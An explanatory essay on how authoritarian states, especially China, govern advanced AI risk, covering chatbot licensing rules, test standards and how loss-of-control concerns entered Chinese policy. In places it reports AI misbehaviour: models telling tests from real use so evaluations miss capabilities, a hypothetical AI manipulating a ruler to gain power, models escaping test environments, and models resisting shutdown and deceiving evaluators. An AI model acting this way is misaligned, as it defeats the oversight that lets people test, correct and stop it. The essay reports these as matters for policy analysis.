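# How authoritarian states govern the risks of advanced AI

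## The question and the arguments on each side

An authoritarian state is one whose rulers face few independent checks and whose voters cannot remove them through free and fair elections. Several such states build or buy advanced artificial intelligence. They can often write rules quickly and make companies obey them, but people disagree about whether they are better placed than democracies to deal with the technology's worst dangers. China is the most important case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists twelve language systems as examples of the current technology, of which five come from Chinese developers and none from Russia or the Gulf.

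### Which states count as authoritarian

Regimes of the World, a classification published by Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg in 2018, sorts regimes into four classes. It uses data from V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project that collects expert ratings of political institutions in 202 countries and territories. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive and lacks basic freedoms such as expression and association. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but the freedoms and the fairness of the vote fall short. An electoral democracy holds free and fair elections, and a liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive.

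V-Dem's latest report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), classes China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among 35 closed autocracies and Russia among 57 electoral autocracies. None of the four is in the "grey zone", where measurement error leaves a country's class in doubt. However, V-Dem's steering committee does not officially endorse the classification, and the electoral autocracy category is broad, including Singapore, India and Hungary. The report also moves the United States down from liberal to electoral democracy, largely because checks on the president have weakened. The difference between autocracies and democracies is therefore partly one of degree.

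China's government rejects the label "authoritarian". In the white paper *China: Democracy That Works*, the State Council Information Office (2021) described the country as a "whole-process people's democracy" and called it undemocratic to judge the world's political systems by a single standard. China Daily (2026) reported that in May 2026 a Chinese spokeswoman dismissed "democracy versus authoritarianism" as a false narrative, though she applied the word "authoritarian" to Taiwan's government. The white paper confirms that China has no opposition parties and that its eight smaller parties accept the Communist Party's leadership. Both sides therefore agree that voters cannot replace the leadership with a rival party, but they disagree about what democracy requires.

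### The dangers at issue

Advanced AI here means general-purpose AI, in which a single model, trained on very large amounts of data, can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few firms can afford this, which makes regulation easier in one respect, because the state has few developers to oversee.

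Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, or damage at least on the scale of a major disaster. One route is misuse. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological or chemical weapons. The other route is loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it.

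How seriously to take the risk of losing control of AI is an open question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas. It also noted that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous capability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible but still calls for continued monitoring and research. Governments therefore face what the safety report calls an "evidence dilemma", because early rules may be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof may mean acting too late. A state's record on already visible harms, such as online fraud, is a poor guide to how it will handle loss of control.

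Some developers also publish a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how it behaves. Anyone can run or modify an open-weight model, its safeguards are easier to remove, and the developer cannot recall it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of such models as a shared international concern, because the risks cross borders and release is irreversible. A state that relies on giving orders can forbid a company to publish weights, but once they are published, people all over the world can hold copies, many of them outside the state's jurisdiction.

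### The case for an advantage

Suppose a government concludes that some class of models is too dangerous to release. In a liberal democracy, it must get a bill through the legislature, defend the law in court and keep it from being repealed after the next election, while the companies pay lobbyists to weaken it. An authoritarian government skips most of this. It issues the rule by decree and applies it to firms that depend on the state for licences and credit and have little hope of winning a lawsuit against the government. Those firms have no election campaign to fund and cannot turn voters against a minister. Leaders who expect to be in office fifteen years from now also have a reason to make sacrifices today for safety that benefits them later, which a politician with an election in two years may not.

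The Chinese government itself stresses this argument. Its State Council Information Office says that the Chinese system minimises internal friction and has "the ability to pool resources to accomplish major initiatives", and that state power serves the people "rather than capital".

In *The 30-Day problem*, a 2026 essay she wrote as a public-policy student, Lorna Enow imagines Beijing deciding on a Monday to put a new model into its surveillance apparatus and running it nationwide by Friday. The example is hypothetical, and it illustrates fast deployment. A government that can move towards a danger that quickly is no safer for its speed unless something makes it want to stop.

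Lobbying also continues without elections, but it happens inside the government, where ministries argue for the industries they sponsor and provinces for their local employers. A defender can correctly answer that the leadership is free to overrule them all. The argument that authoritarian rulers can plan for the long term is weaker, because it applies to rulers who feel secure. A ruler who fears a coup within months has a shorter horizon than almost any elected president. A ruling party may outlast its leader and plan accordingly, but that requires orderly succession, which many authoritarian states lack.

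### Power to command and power to know

The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished two meanings of "a powerful state". Despotic power is the range of actions that a state elite can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. It includes the ability to tax income at source, keep and retrieve records on everybody, and get an order obeyed in a distant province. In Mann's example, a despot can shout "off with his head", but the order works only if the person is at hand.

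A state can have either kind of power without the other. Ancient Rome had a great deal of despotic power and little infrastructural power, while modern capitalist democracies are the reverse. Medieval European kingdoms had little of either. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union tended towards having both, but Mann thought their despotic power had probably reduced their infrastructural power somewhat, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. He suggested this in a theoretical essay and did not measure it. If he is right, the ability to punish and the ability to get things done partly trade off, whereas those who argue for an authoritarian advantage treat them as the same ability.

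Even a state with infrastructural power may lack accurate information. It may hold a file on every citizen and still receive false production figures from every factory. With AI, the gap between what a state can do and what it knows is wide. A ministry with the power to close a laboratory can do so immediately, but to know whether it should, it needs people who can test a model for dangerous capabilities and who will report honestly what they find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers have reasons to keep such knowledge to themselves. Tests before release also do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. Democracies have this problem too, but critics of authoritarian rule claim that fear makes it worse.

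### The case against

The classic explanation comes from the economist Ronald Wintrobe, who argued in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998) that a dictator can command worship but cannot find out whether it is sincere. His example is Nero, who entered musical contests while he was emperor and was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him. In December 1989, four days before his execution, Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled to cheer him, and was evidently astonished when it jeered.

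Wintrobe was concerned with loyalty. Applying his point to technical dangers requires the further claim that officials who report a fault are often admitting their own. A governor who has promised the central government a thriving AI industry, for example, has a strong reason to describe a near miss as a success. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has since modelled the original idea formally. When a regime is repressive enough, its ruler must either mobilise his security forces against a threat that may not exist or hold back and risk leaving a real one unchecked. But repression also leaves the opposition unsure how popular he is, and this shared uncertainty may protect him. It does not protect him against a reactor fault or a dangerous AI model, because these do not depend on what anyone believes.

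Rulers know that people flatter them, and they set up ways around it. According to a review of Wintrobe's book published by the Independent Institute, an American think tank, they cultivate networks of loyal clients. China's government lists petition websites, telephone hotlines and "leaders' mailboxes" among its channels for hearing from the public. A stronger reply, specific to AI, is that much of the warning about catastrophic risk is in open scientific literature, where any leader's advisers can read it, and a scientist who describes a hypothetical danger accuses nobody. That seems right for the early stage, but it will hold less well once a particular laboratory has a dangerous model and a minister has publicly backed the project.

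Some scholars dispute the view that a single will at the top decides policy. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied energy decisions, including the Three Gorges dam, and found that ministries and provinces bargained at length because bodies of equal rank could not give one another orders. Political scientists call this fragmented authoritarianism. Applied to AI, it would mean that the security services, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the city that hosts the companies each control part of the decision, and that rules come out late or weak. This bargaining takes place below the leadership and probably ends when the leadership cares enough. But a few leaders can attend to only so many issues, and someone has to persuade them to make AI risk a priority.

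Authoritarian states also have fewer ways to find out what went wrong. Where the state controls the press and the courts, a journalist cannot print leaked test results, an injured person cannot force a company to hand over documents, and no opposition party gains by asking questions. Enow argues that failures compound without independent review. China's State Council Information Office agrees that unchecked power "is always likely to run out of control", but maintains that party discipline, legal limits and an anti-corruption campaign provide the check. But the people who enforce these checks answer to the party they supervise. A better reply is that courts and newspapers act too late to prevent a true catastrophe in any country. They are still useful for near misses and smaller accidents, which a government can learn from only if somebody makes them known.

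Critics also doubt the motive. A regime that puts its own survival first will police AI for threats to itself, above all dissent, and may neglect dangers that threaten only the public. Elected politicians also want to stay in power, but the people they have failed can vote them out. Rivalry between states gives rulers of every kind a further reason to delay restricting AI. The counterargument is that a large enough disaster would threaten the regime too, and that the prospect of losing control of a powerful AI system should alarm rulers who are intent on keeping control. Self-interest would then lead them to protect the public, provided they believe the danger is real.

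That answer does not cover the danger that AI could entrench a dictatorship. Every dictator has needed soldiers who will shoot, police who will make arrests and censors who will read the mail, and such people can refuse. If AI systems took over surveillance and censorship, and eventually the use of force, a ruler would no longer depend on these people, and his regime could become nearly impossible to remove. An entrenched dictatorship need not involve mass death, so it is a borderline case of catastrophic AI risk, but it might last longer than most disasters. Rulers will not guard against this danger because they stand to gain from it. It also complicates the case for strict state control of models and chips, which might prevent misuse or loss of control of AI but would give whoever ran it the means to entrench their own power.

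The best reply is that a ruler who means to depend on such systems needs them to obey, and so has a selfish reason to fund research on keeping AI under control. That research helps with loss of control but does nothing against entrenchment, since an obedient system is what the ruler wants. An elected government could be tempted in the same way, but courts, legislators and voters would at least have a chance to stop it.

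The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that dictators should fear AI. An AI system trying to gain power in a dictatorship would need to learn how to manipulate only one suspicious man, whereas in a democracy it would have to get past a legislature, courts, regional governments and the press. His precedent is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and knew only what Sejanus, the commander of his guard, chose to tell him about Rome. A ruler who relies on an algorithm to identify which of his generals is plotting puts himself in the same position. If he creates an independent body to check the algorithm, that body will also limit his own power.

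Few modern dictators rule alone, and the party, army and police around a leader have their own reasons to notice a usurper. Democracies are vulnerable too. In experiments, AI-generated text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, and in a democracy many people's beliefs matter politically. Harari's scenario also requires capabilities that the safety report's experts did not find in the systems they assessed. What remains of his argument is that where power is concentrated, there are fewer people to deceive and fewer who might catch the deception. This gives an autocrat a better reason for caution than most of the arguments on his own side.

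### Four questions to ask of any case

These disputes concern things one can look for in an actual episode. Wintrobe's dilemma is about whether warnings reach those in charge. The arguments over survival, horizons and entrenchment are about whether rulers have a motive to act. The work of Mann and of Lieberthal and Oksenberg addresses whether the state can compel compliance, and the argument about courts and the press addresses whether anyone exposes and corrects mistakes. Authoritarian states look strongest in their power to compel, but that power alone does not establish an advantage, because a state that fails at any one of these can still end up with the disaster.

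| Question | Evidence for an advantage | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Do warnings reach those in charge? | Subordinates report a danger early, even when it embarrasses a favoured project | Subordinates hide it, and leaders learn of it from foreigners or from the accident |
| Do rulers have a motive to act? | They accept a real cost, such as a delayed product, to reduce a danger to the public | They act only on threats to their rule, or only after a scandal |
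| Can the state compel compliance? | Firms and agencies stop dangerous work on order, sooner than in comparable democracies | Rules stay voluntary, agencies work against each other, or firms evade them |
| Does anyone expose and correct mistakes? | An inquiry establishes the causes and the rules change before a second accident | The state punishes whoever spoke up, and the fault recurs |

Some evidence is weaker than it looks. A chatbot's refusal to discuss forbidden politics proves that the state can make a company comply, but not that the chatbot would also refuse to help with pathogens. A strategy document that mentions loss of control shows that somebody has heard the warning, but not that anyone has given anything up to act on it. A clean accident record is the weakest evidence, because outsiders can't distinguish a state that hides its accidents from one that has none. A failure counts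 against authoritarian rule only if democracies handle the same problem better, and establishing that requires comparing many states. No state has yet been through an AI catastrophe, so the only complete episodes to study come from older dangers: nuclear power, pathogens and human gene editing.

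## China's licensing of public AI services

China has shown that it can quickly impose binding rules on an AI industry when its leaders consider a risk urgent. In this case, the risk was that algorithms and chatbots would spread politically or socially forbidden material. To keep such material out of online services, an aim known as content security, regulators have built what amounts to a licensing system. A company must test its model and file it with the state before offering a general chatbot to the Chinese public.

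### Five sets of binding rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's main internet and AI regulator, issued all five sets of rules with other ministries. Rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what a user sees next, took effect in March 2022 and required influential services to file their algorithms with the CAC. Rules on "deep synthesis", or synthetic media, followed in January 2023. The Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, the labelling rules on 1 September 2025, and the rules on human-like AI companions on 15 July 2026.

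The Interim Measures are the main rules in the system. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and enacted the final version on 10 July. It saved time by reusing older rules. Article 17 of AGORA's English text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), refers providers to the algorithm rules for the filing procedure, and Article 12 refers them to the deep synthesis rules for labels.

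The 2025 labelling rules require both visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content. China marks mandatory technical standards "GB" and recommended ones, which are legally voluntary, "GB/T". According to a compliance guide by Tech Jacks Solutions, four standards for generative AI took effect in 2025, and only the labelling standard is mandatory.

The companion rules apply to services that offer continuous emotional interaction. They ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other companions. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China from the Beijing- and Singapore-based organisation Concordia AI, reports that the December 2025 draft would have required a human to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. The final text requires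 only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact.

### One chatbot from application to launch

Article 2 of the Interim Measures covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. The Measures would therefore apply to a company that released its own language model as a public chatbot, but not if only its own engineers used the model. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define this phrase, but it very likely covers a chatbot that will discuss anything with anyone.

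Because the company is offering its own model, it needs a national filing with the CAC, which it starts at its local cyberspace office. If it had only built an app on another company's filed model, it would register with the local office instead.

Article 4 requires the service to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and exclude prohibited content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. The company must also prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and fair competition, protect people's health, privacy and reputation, and take effective measures to make the service more transparent and accurate.

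A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets tests for these duties and lists 31 risks. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published a translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is only recommended, but according to its introduction it supports filing, registration and testing, so a company that ignored it would presumably have to satisfy the reviewers in some other way.

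| Group | Risks | Minimum test questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values (8) | Inciting subversion of state power or overthrow of the socialist system; endangering national security and interests or harming the national image; inciting separatism or undermining unity and stability; promoting terrorism or extremism; promoting ethnic hatred; promoting violence, obscenity or pornography; spreading false and harmful information; other legally prohibited content | 50 |
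| Discrimination (9) | By ethnicity; belief; nationality; region; gender; age; occupation; health; other types | 50 |
| Commercial violations (5) | Infringing intellectual property; violating business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; monopolistic or unfair competition; other violations | 20 |
| Violations of others' rights (7) | Endangering physical or mental health; unauthorised use of a likeness; damaging reputation; damaging honour; infringing privacy; infringing personal information rights; infringing other rights | 20 |
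| Failings in sensitive services such as medicine and finance (2) | Grossly inaccurate content; unreliable content that does not help the user | 20 |

The checks begin with the training data. The company must reject any source in which more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must also keep a library of at least 10,000 filter keywords and update it every week.

The company then assembles three banks of test questions and updates them monthly. The first has at least 2,000 questions that test for the 31 risks. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". The minimums in the table account for 1,130 questions in the first bank (17 risks with 50 each and 14 with 20 each), and the company decides how to distribute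 the remaining 870.

Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the largest bank and read the model's answers. They also run at least 1,000 through automated checks. In both cases, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. They then draw at least 300 questions from each of the other two banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of those it should answer.

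Suppose the Hangzhou chatbot gives 930 clean answers out of 1,000 in each check, which is a pass at 93%. It also refuses 288 of the 300 forbidden questions, above the required 285. But it refuses 21 of the 300 legitimate questions, and the limit is 15. Because the model has to meet every requirement, it fails for being too cautious. The company has to train it to discuss Chinese politics acceptably, since refusing whenever somebody mentions the subject wouldn't solve the problem.

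The cyberspace authorities review the filing together with other departments. Article 19 lets officials demand an explanation of the training data, the model and its algorithms. If the filing succeeds, the company must display the model's name and filing number in the product. The Measures set no deadline for a decision and offer no appeal. They use the term "filing" rather than permission, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes providers as having to pass an assessment before deployment.

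After a service launches, Article 14 requires the company to stop and remove any illegal content it discovers, retrain the model and report to the authorities. Under Article 21, officials penalize violations using existing laws such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws do not cover a violation, officials can warn the company, criticize it publicly or order it to correct the fault, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Some violations can lead to criminal charges.

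### How many services comply

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed national filings for 1,245 services and local registrations for another 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The number of filed services rose from 64 at the end of 2023 to 302 at the end of 2024, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), and to 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). These figures count services and do not equal the number of models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

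Foreign companies comply too. Apple has completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Article 20 lets the authorities use "technical measures", which in practice means blocking, against providers outside the mainland who break the rules.

There is less evidence on enforcement. The CAC's announcement counts completed filings but not refusals, so outsiders cannot work out how often models fail. Bird & Bird's *China TMT*, an international law firm's bulletin, reported in late 2025 that the CAC was concentrating on abuses of AI such as impersonation. The CAC says it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse that year. The campaign shows that regulators pursue small apps, but it reveals little about how strictly they test a leading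 developer's newest model. CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654, given "cutthroat competition" and the pace at which Chinese companies replace their models.

### Why content security comes first

The amount of testing required for each risk is better evidence of priority than the order of the list. The standard requires at least 200 filter keywords for each risk in the socialist core values group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but sets no minimum for the other groups. The bank of questions that a model should refuse has to cover only those first two groups, so a company could meet the requirement without any questions about privacy or trade secrets.

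Other draft rules also put national security first. The list of banned content in the draft companion rules began with threats to national security and harm to national honour (Mayer Brown, 2026). A November 2026 draft on data for AI, covered in etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026), lists harm to national security first among the kinds of output that companies must prevent.

The most obvious reason for licensing is political. A party that permits no opposition has to care about what people read, and a chatbot that writes each user a private answer is harder to supervise than a newspaper. More than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to ABC Color. Article 17 reflects this political concern by requiring an assessment of any service that can move opinion or mobilise people, regardless of how dangerous it is in other respects.

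Habit also shapes China's approach. In an interview in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Dai Xin, a law professor at Peking University, attributes the approach to tools and experience from regulating social media, online games and e-commerce. The CAC already had local offices and working relationships with the platforms. Forbidden speech is also comparatively easy to test for, since an official can read an answer and judge it immediately. Testing whether a model could help a novice grow a pathogen takes specialists and much more time.

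Besides maintaining political control, the authorities act on visible social harms. The companion rules became stricter for children while they became looser for companies, and teenagers' relationships with virtual partners do not threaten Communist Party rule. This is fair evidence of a motive to protect the public, at least where the harm is familiar and parents are likely to complain about it.

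### What changed between the draft and the final text

The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures was much stricter than the version that took effect (AGORA, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, 2023).

| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use, as well as public services | Public services only |
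| Security assessment | Every provider, before offering a service to the public | Providers whose services can influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Accuracy | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Effective measures to increase them |
| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | No such article |
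| Forbidden output | Retraining within three months to prevent a repeat | Prompt action and retraining, with no fixed period, plus a report to the authorities |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases | None of its own; other laws apply |

Some of the draft's demands were close to impossible to meet. No developer knows how to guarantee that a language model will always tell the truth, so a regulator who enforced the April text literally would have had to close the industry. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) attributes the substantial revision to public feedback and finds the final text more tolerant of immature services. That feedback did not necessarily come from companies, but almost every change in the table reduced their costs. The Library of Congress (2023) also notes that the general duty to undergo an assessment in the draft's Article 6 was narrowed in Article 17 of the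 final text.

The final text also reflects economic policy. Article 3 promises "equal emphasis on development and security", and Article 6 encourages Chinese companies to develop their own algorithms and chips. The seven bodies that issued the text include the state planning agency and the ministries for science and industry. The process resembles the bargaining among ministries that Lieberthal and Oksenberg found in Chinese energy policy, although it took only three months.

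Companies later helped write the tests. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud are listed among the organisations that drafted GB/T 45654, alongside universities and a research institute of the police ministry. Their involvement has benefits because developers know how their models behave, but it also means the companies helped set the pass marks for their own models.

The state relaxed requirements that would have made compliance costly, but it kept almost all of the draft's political prohibitions on what chatbots may say about its rule. The final text dropped a ban on content that might upset "economic order or social order", while the rules on subversion, separatism and harm to national unity stayed. A future rule on catastrophic risk would meet the same economic objections, and it is unclear whether the leadership would defend it as firmly as the political prohibitions.

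### The delayed AI law

All these rules are ministerial regulations. As of 4 November 2026, China had no unified national law dedicated to AI, according to the summary of Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025.

Both plans for 2026 revived the idea in vaguer terms. The State Council's plan calls for faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese laws, listed the subject as a preparatory project, to be deliberated when circumstances allow. IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reports that an official of the planning agency promised on 31 July to speed up the law. The agency discussed it again at a press conference on 3 November.

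Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defends the delay in the Legal Daily interview. He argues that short, specific rules already deal with practical problems, and that AI's uses differ so much between industries that a general law could end up as a set of empty principles. In the meantime, he says, court cases and local experiments can provide experience. Two articles in state media in April 2026 went further and argued that conditions were "not ripe" because a systematic law would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. Industrial policy also plays a part. Zhi wants any law to emphasize innovation and remove obstacles to AI's development. Ministerial rules are easier to change than a statute, which suits a government that has not decided how far to slow its companies down.

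Scholars have already drafted AI laws, though none of the drafts has official force. Groups at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law each wrote a model law of around 30 pages, and a group at Nanjing University published a 13-page "basic law" in April 2026. According to AI Safety in China, the Nanjing draft would prohibit some uses outright, including terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and would limit the state's own use of AI. Its high-risk class includes systems capable of large-scale dissemination or "social mobilization", a phrase that also appears in the Interim Measures.

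The legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to cover AI risk monitoring, risk assessment and security oversight, and to support the use of AI in cyber defence. Zhi considers the new provisions a solid legal basis for keeping AI reliable and controllable. They give regulators a firmer basis than a ministerial rule, but they are general and set no limit on a model's capabilities. The Supreme People's Court issued 24 points of guidance on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. *Пекин приручает ИИ* (2026), a column in the Russian business daily Vedomosti, calls them China's first comprehensive judicial rules on AI but notes that they are not a law.

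### Could the same system control catastrophic risk?

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that China's current measures mainly target content and ordinary security problems, but argue that assessment before release, continuous monitoring and rapid response could extend to more severe threats.

Much of the licensing process would also work for regulating the risks of frontier models. Companies already submit models before launch and repeat their tests after important updates. Officials can demand technical information and suspend a service. The CAC has processed more than a thousand filings, and the few frontier developers would add little to its workload. If the leadership wanted to add questions about biological weapons to the test banks, the CAC could probably do so within months, judging by the 2023 timetable.

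The tests would be poorly suited to assessing dangerous capabilities. Zhang and colleagues read the numerical thresholds in GB/T 45654 as a sign that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based" standards, but the thresholds measure a model's answers and refusals. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses to do so scores the same as one that can't. The difference matters once someone bypasses the refusals or, with an open-weight model, trains them away. Regulators would need dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm.

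A 90% pass mark is also poorly suited to catastrophic risks. If the company writes the minimum 50 questions on terrorism and extremism in a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. The chatbot could fail all 25 and still score 97.5% if it passed the rest. Averages are tolerable for insults and factual errors, where each failure does limited damage. But even one complete and correct set of instructions for spreading a pathogen would be unacceptable, and a patient user can ask for them many times.

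The largest gap opened between the April 2023 draft and the final Measures of July 2023, which exempt models that a company does not offer to the public. A developer can therefore train a dangerous system and use it internally without any filing. A loss of control could happen at that stage, before there is a product for the CAC to inspect. The Measures also do not mention the publication of model weights, which suspending a service cannot undo.

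Newer rules partly cover the research stage. Measures from spring 2026 require companies, universities and research institutes to have an ethics committee review any AI project that may pose ethical risks before it proceeds. Outside experts must also review some high-risk projects, though the law firm Latham & Watkins describes these as activities that affect human behaviour, emotions or health. The committees could in principle stop a dangerous experiment, but their members would need to recognise the danger and would be judging their own employer's project.

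California's elected legislature passed Senate Bill 53, which since January 2026 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including loss of control. China's Interim Measures contain no such requirement. But California does not require a state licence for every chatbot, so it has less power than China to stop a launch.

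## How loss of control entered Chinese policy

A few Chinese scientists began to worry about catastrophic AI risk in the late 2010s. Over the following years, China began to include the possibility of losing control of AI in its technical guidance, emergency planning and diplomatic statements. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". However, almost everything China has published about loss of control is non-binding, and the most detailed document also calls AI innovation the first priority.

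### The scientists and their network

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and party documents. In their account, the scientists' concerns gained influence in China after prominent Chinese figures joined the discussion abroad, mainly through the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and a statement on extinction risk from AI by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. AI safety then became a legitimate subject for Chinese policy, though it ranked below economic growth.

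After the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. The Chinese group responded with a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which it launched in February 2025 alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its leading members include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council.

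CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University. It includes the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little background in AI and coordinates bodies such as the national semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suspect it may be there to represent industry.

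These people have access to senior party figures, whom Chinese academics often advise. Their success is good evidence that a warning about a hypothetical danger can reach the leadership. It is much less certain that CnAISDA could pass on a warning about a particular Chinese model. It doesn't test models itself, although some of its members do, and its exact relationship with the government is unclear. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to gain a voice in international discussions.

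Even CnAISDA's diplomatic role may shrink. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a world AI organisation proposed by Beijing will replace it as China's main channel for diplomacy on the subject.

### What the leaders have said

Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee and the country's top science official, spoke about AI at Davos in early 2025. According to *AI Safety in China #19*, he called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. He also compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can safely accelerate. In February the leadership issued a new National Emergency Response Plan, which lists AI safety alongside dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks. *AI Safety in China #20* describes a wider rise in attention to AI in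 national security planning during those months.

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen officials, held a study session on AI. Xi told them that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". That June, Singer and colleagues took a recent speech by Xi as a sign that the CnAISDA group might be influencing the leadership.

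The April wording has since spread through the bureaucracy. It appears almost unchanged in the 2026 edition of China's AI safety framework, under the principle on preventing loss of control. In September 2026, when reporters asked about warnings from American AI researchers, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also promised to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). But the phrase is an established Chinese slogan for technology in general, so officials who repeat it may not mean AI that resists its operators.

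Xi's speech in Shanghai is better evidence. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), he asked the authorities to pay close attention to AI's "intrinsic and derivative" risks. These terms come from a technical committee's safety framework. Wen Yuheng, a scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in a 2026 commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews that the framework's first edition concentrated on intrinsic and application risks, and that the second added derivative risks. Xi used these categories within ten months of the second edition, which shows that the experts' work reaches the top leadership, though a leader can give a speech without acting on it.

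Officials below Xi have become more specific. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that on 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. Less than two weeks later the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Wang was describing a loss of control, whereas Chen's warning could reflect the much older worry that a foreign rival has a better weapon.

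### Three editions of one framework

The fullest official treatment is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not legally binding. TC260, China's national technical committee on cybersecurity standards, works under the CAC's guidance on AI and has issued an edition every September since 2024. Each edition classifies AI risks, proposes technical responses and recommends measures for government and industry.

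| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | The same danger could follow a sudden leap in intelligence; developers should build in emergency stops | AI is beginning to improve itself; some models have resisted shutdown and deceived evaluators |
| Weapons and attacks | AI could help people obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons knowledge | Terrorists could obtain such knowledge; developers should keep sensitive weapons data out of training | Attackers could order complex cyberattacks in plain language or build autonomous cyberweapons |
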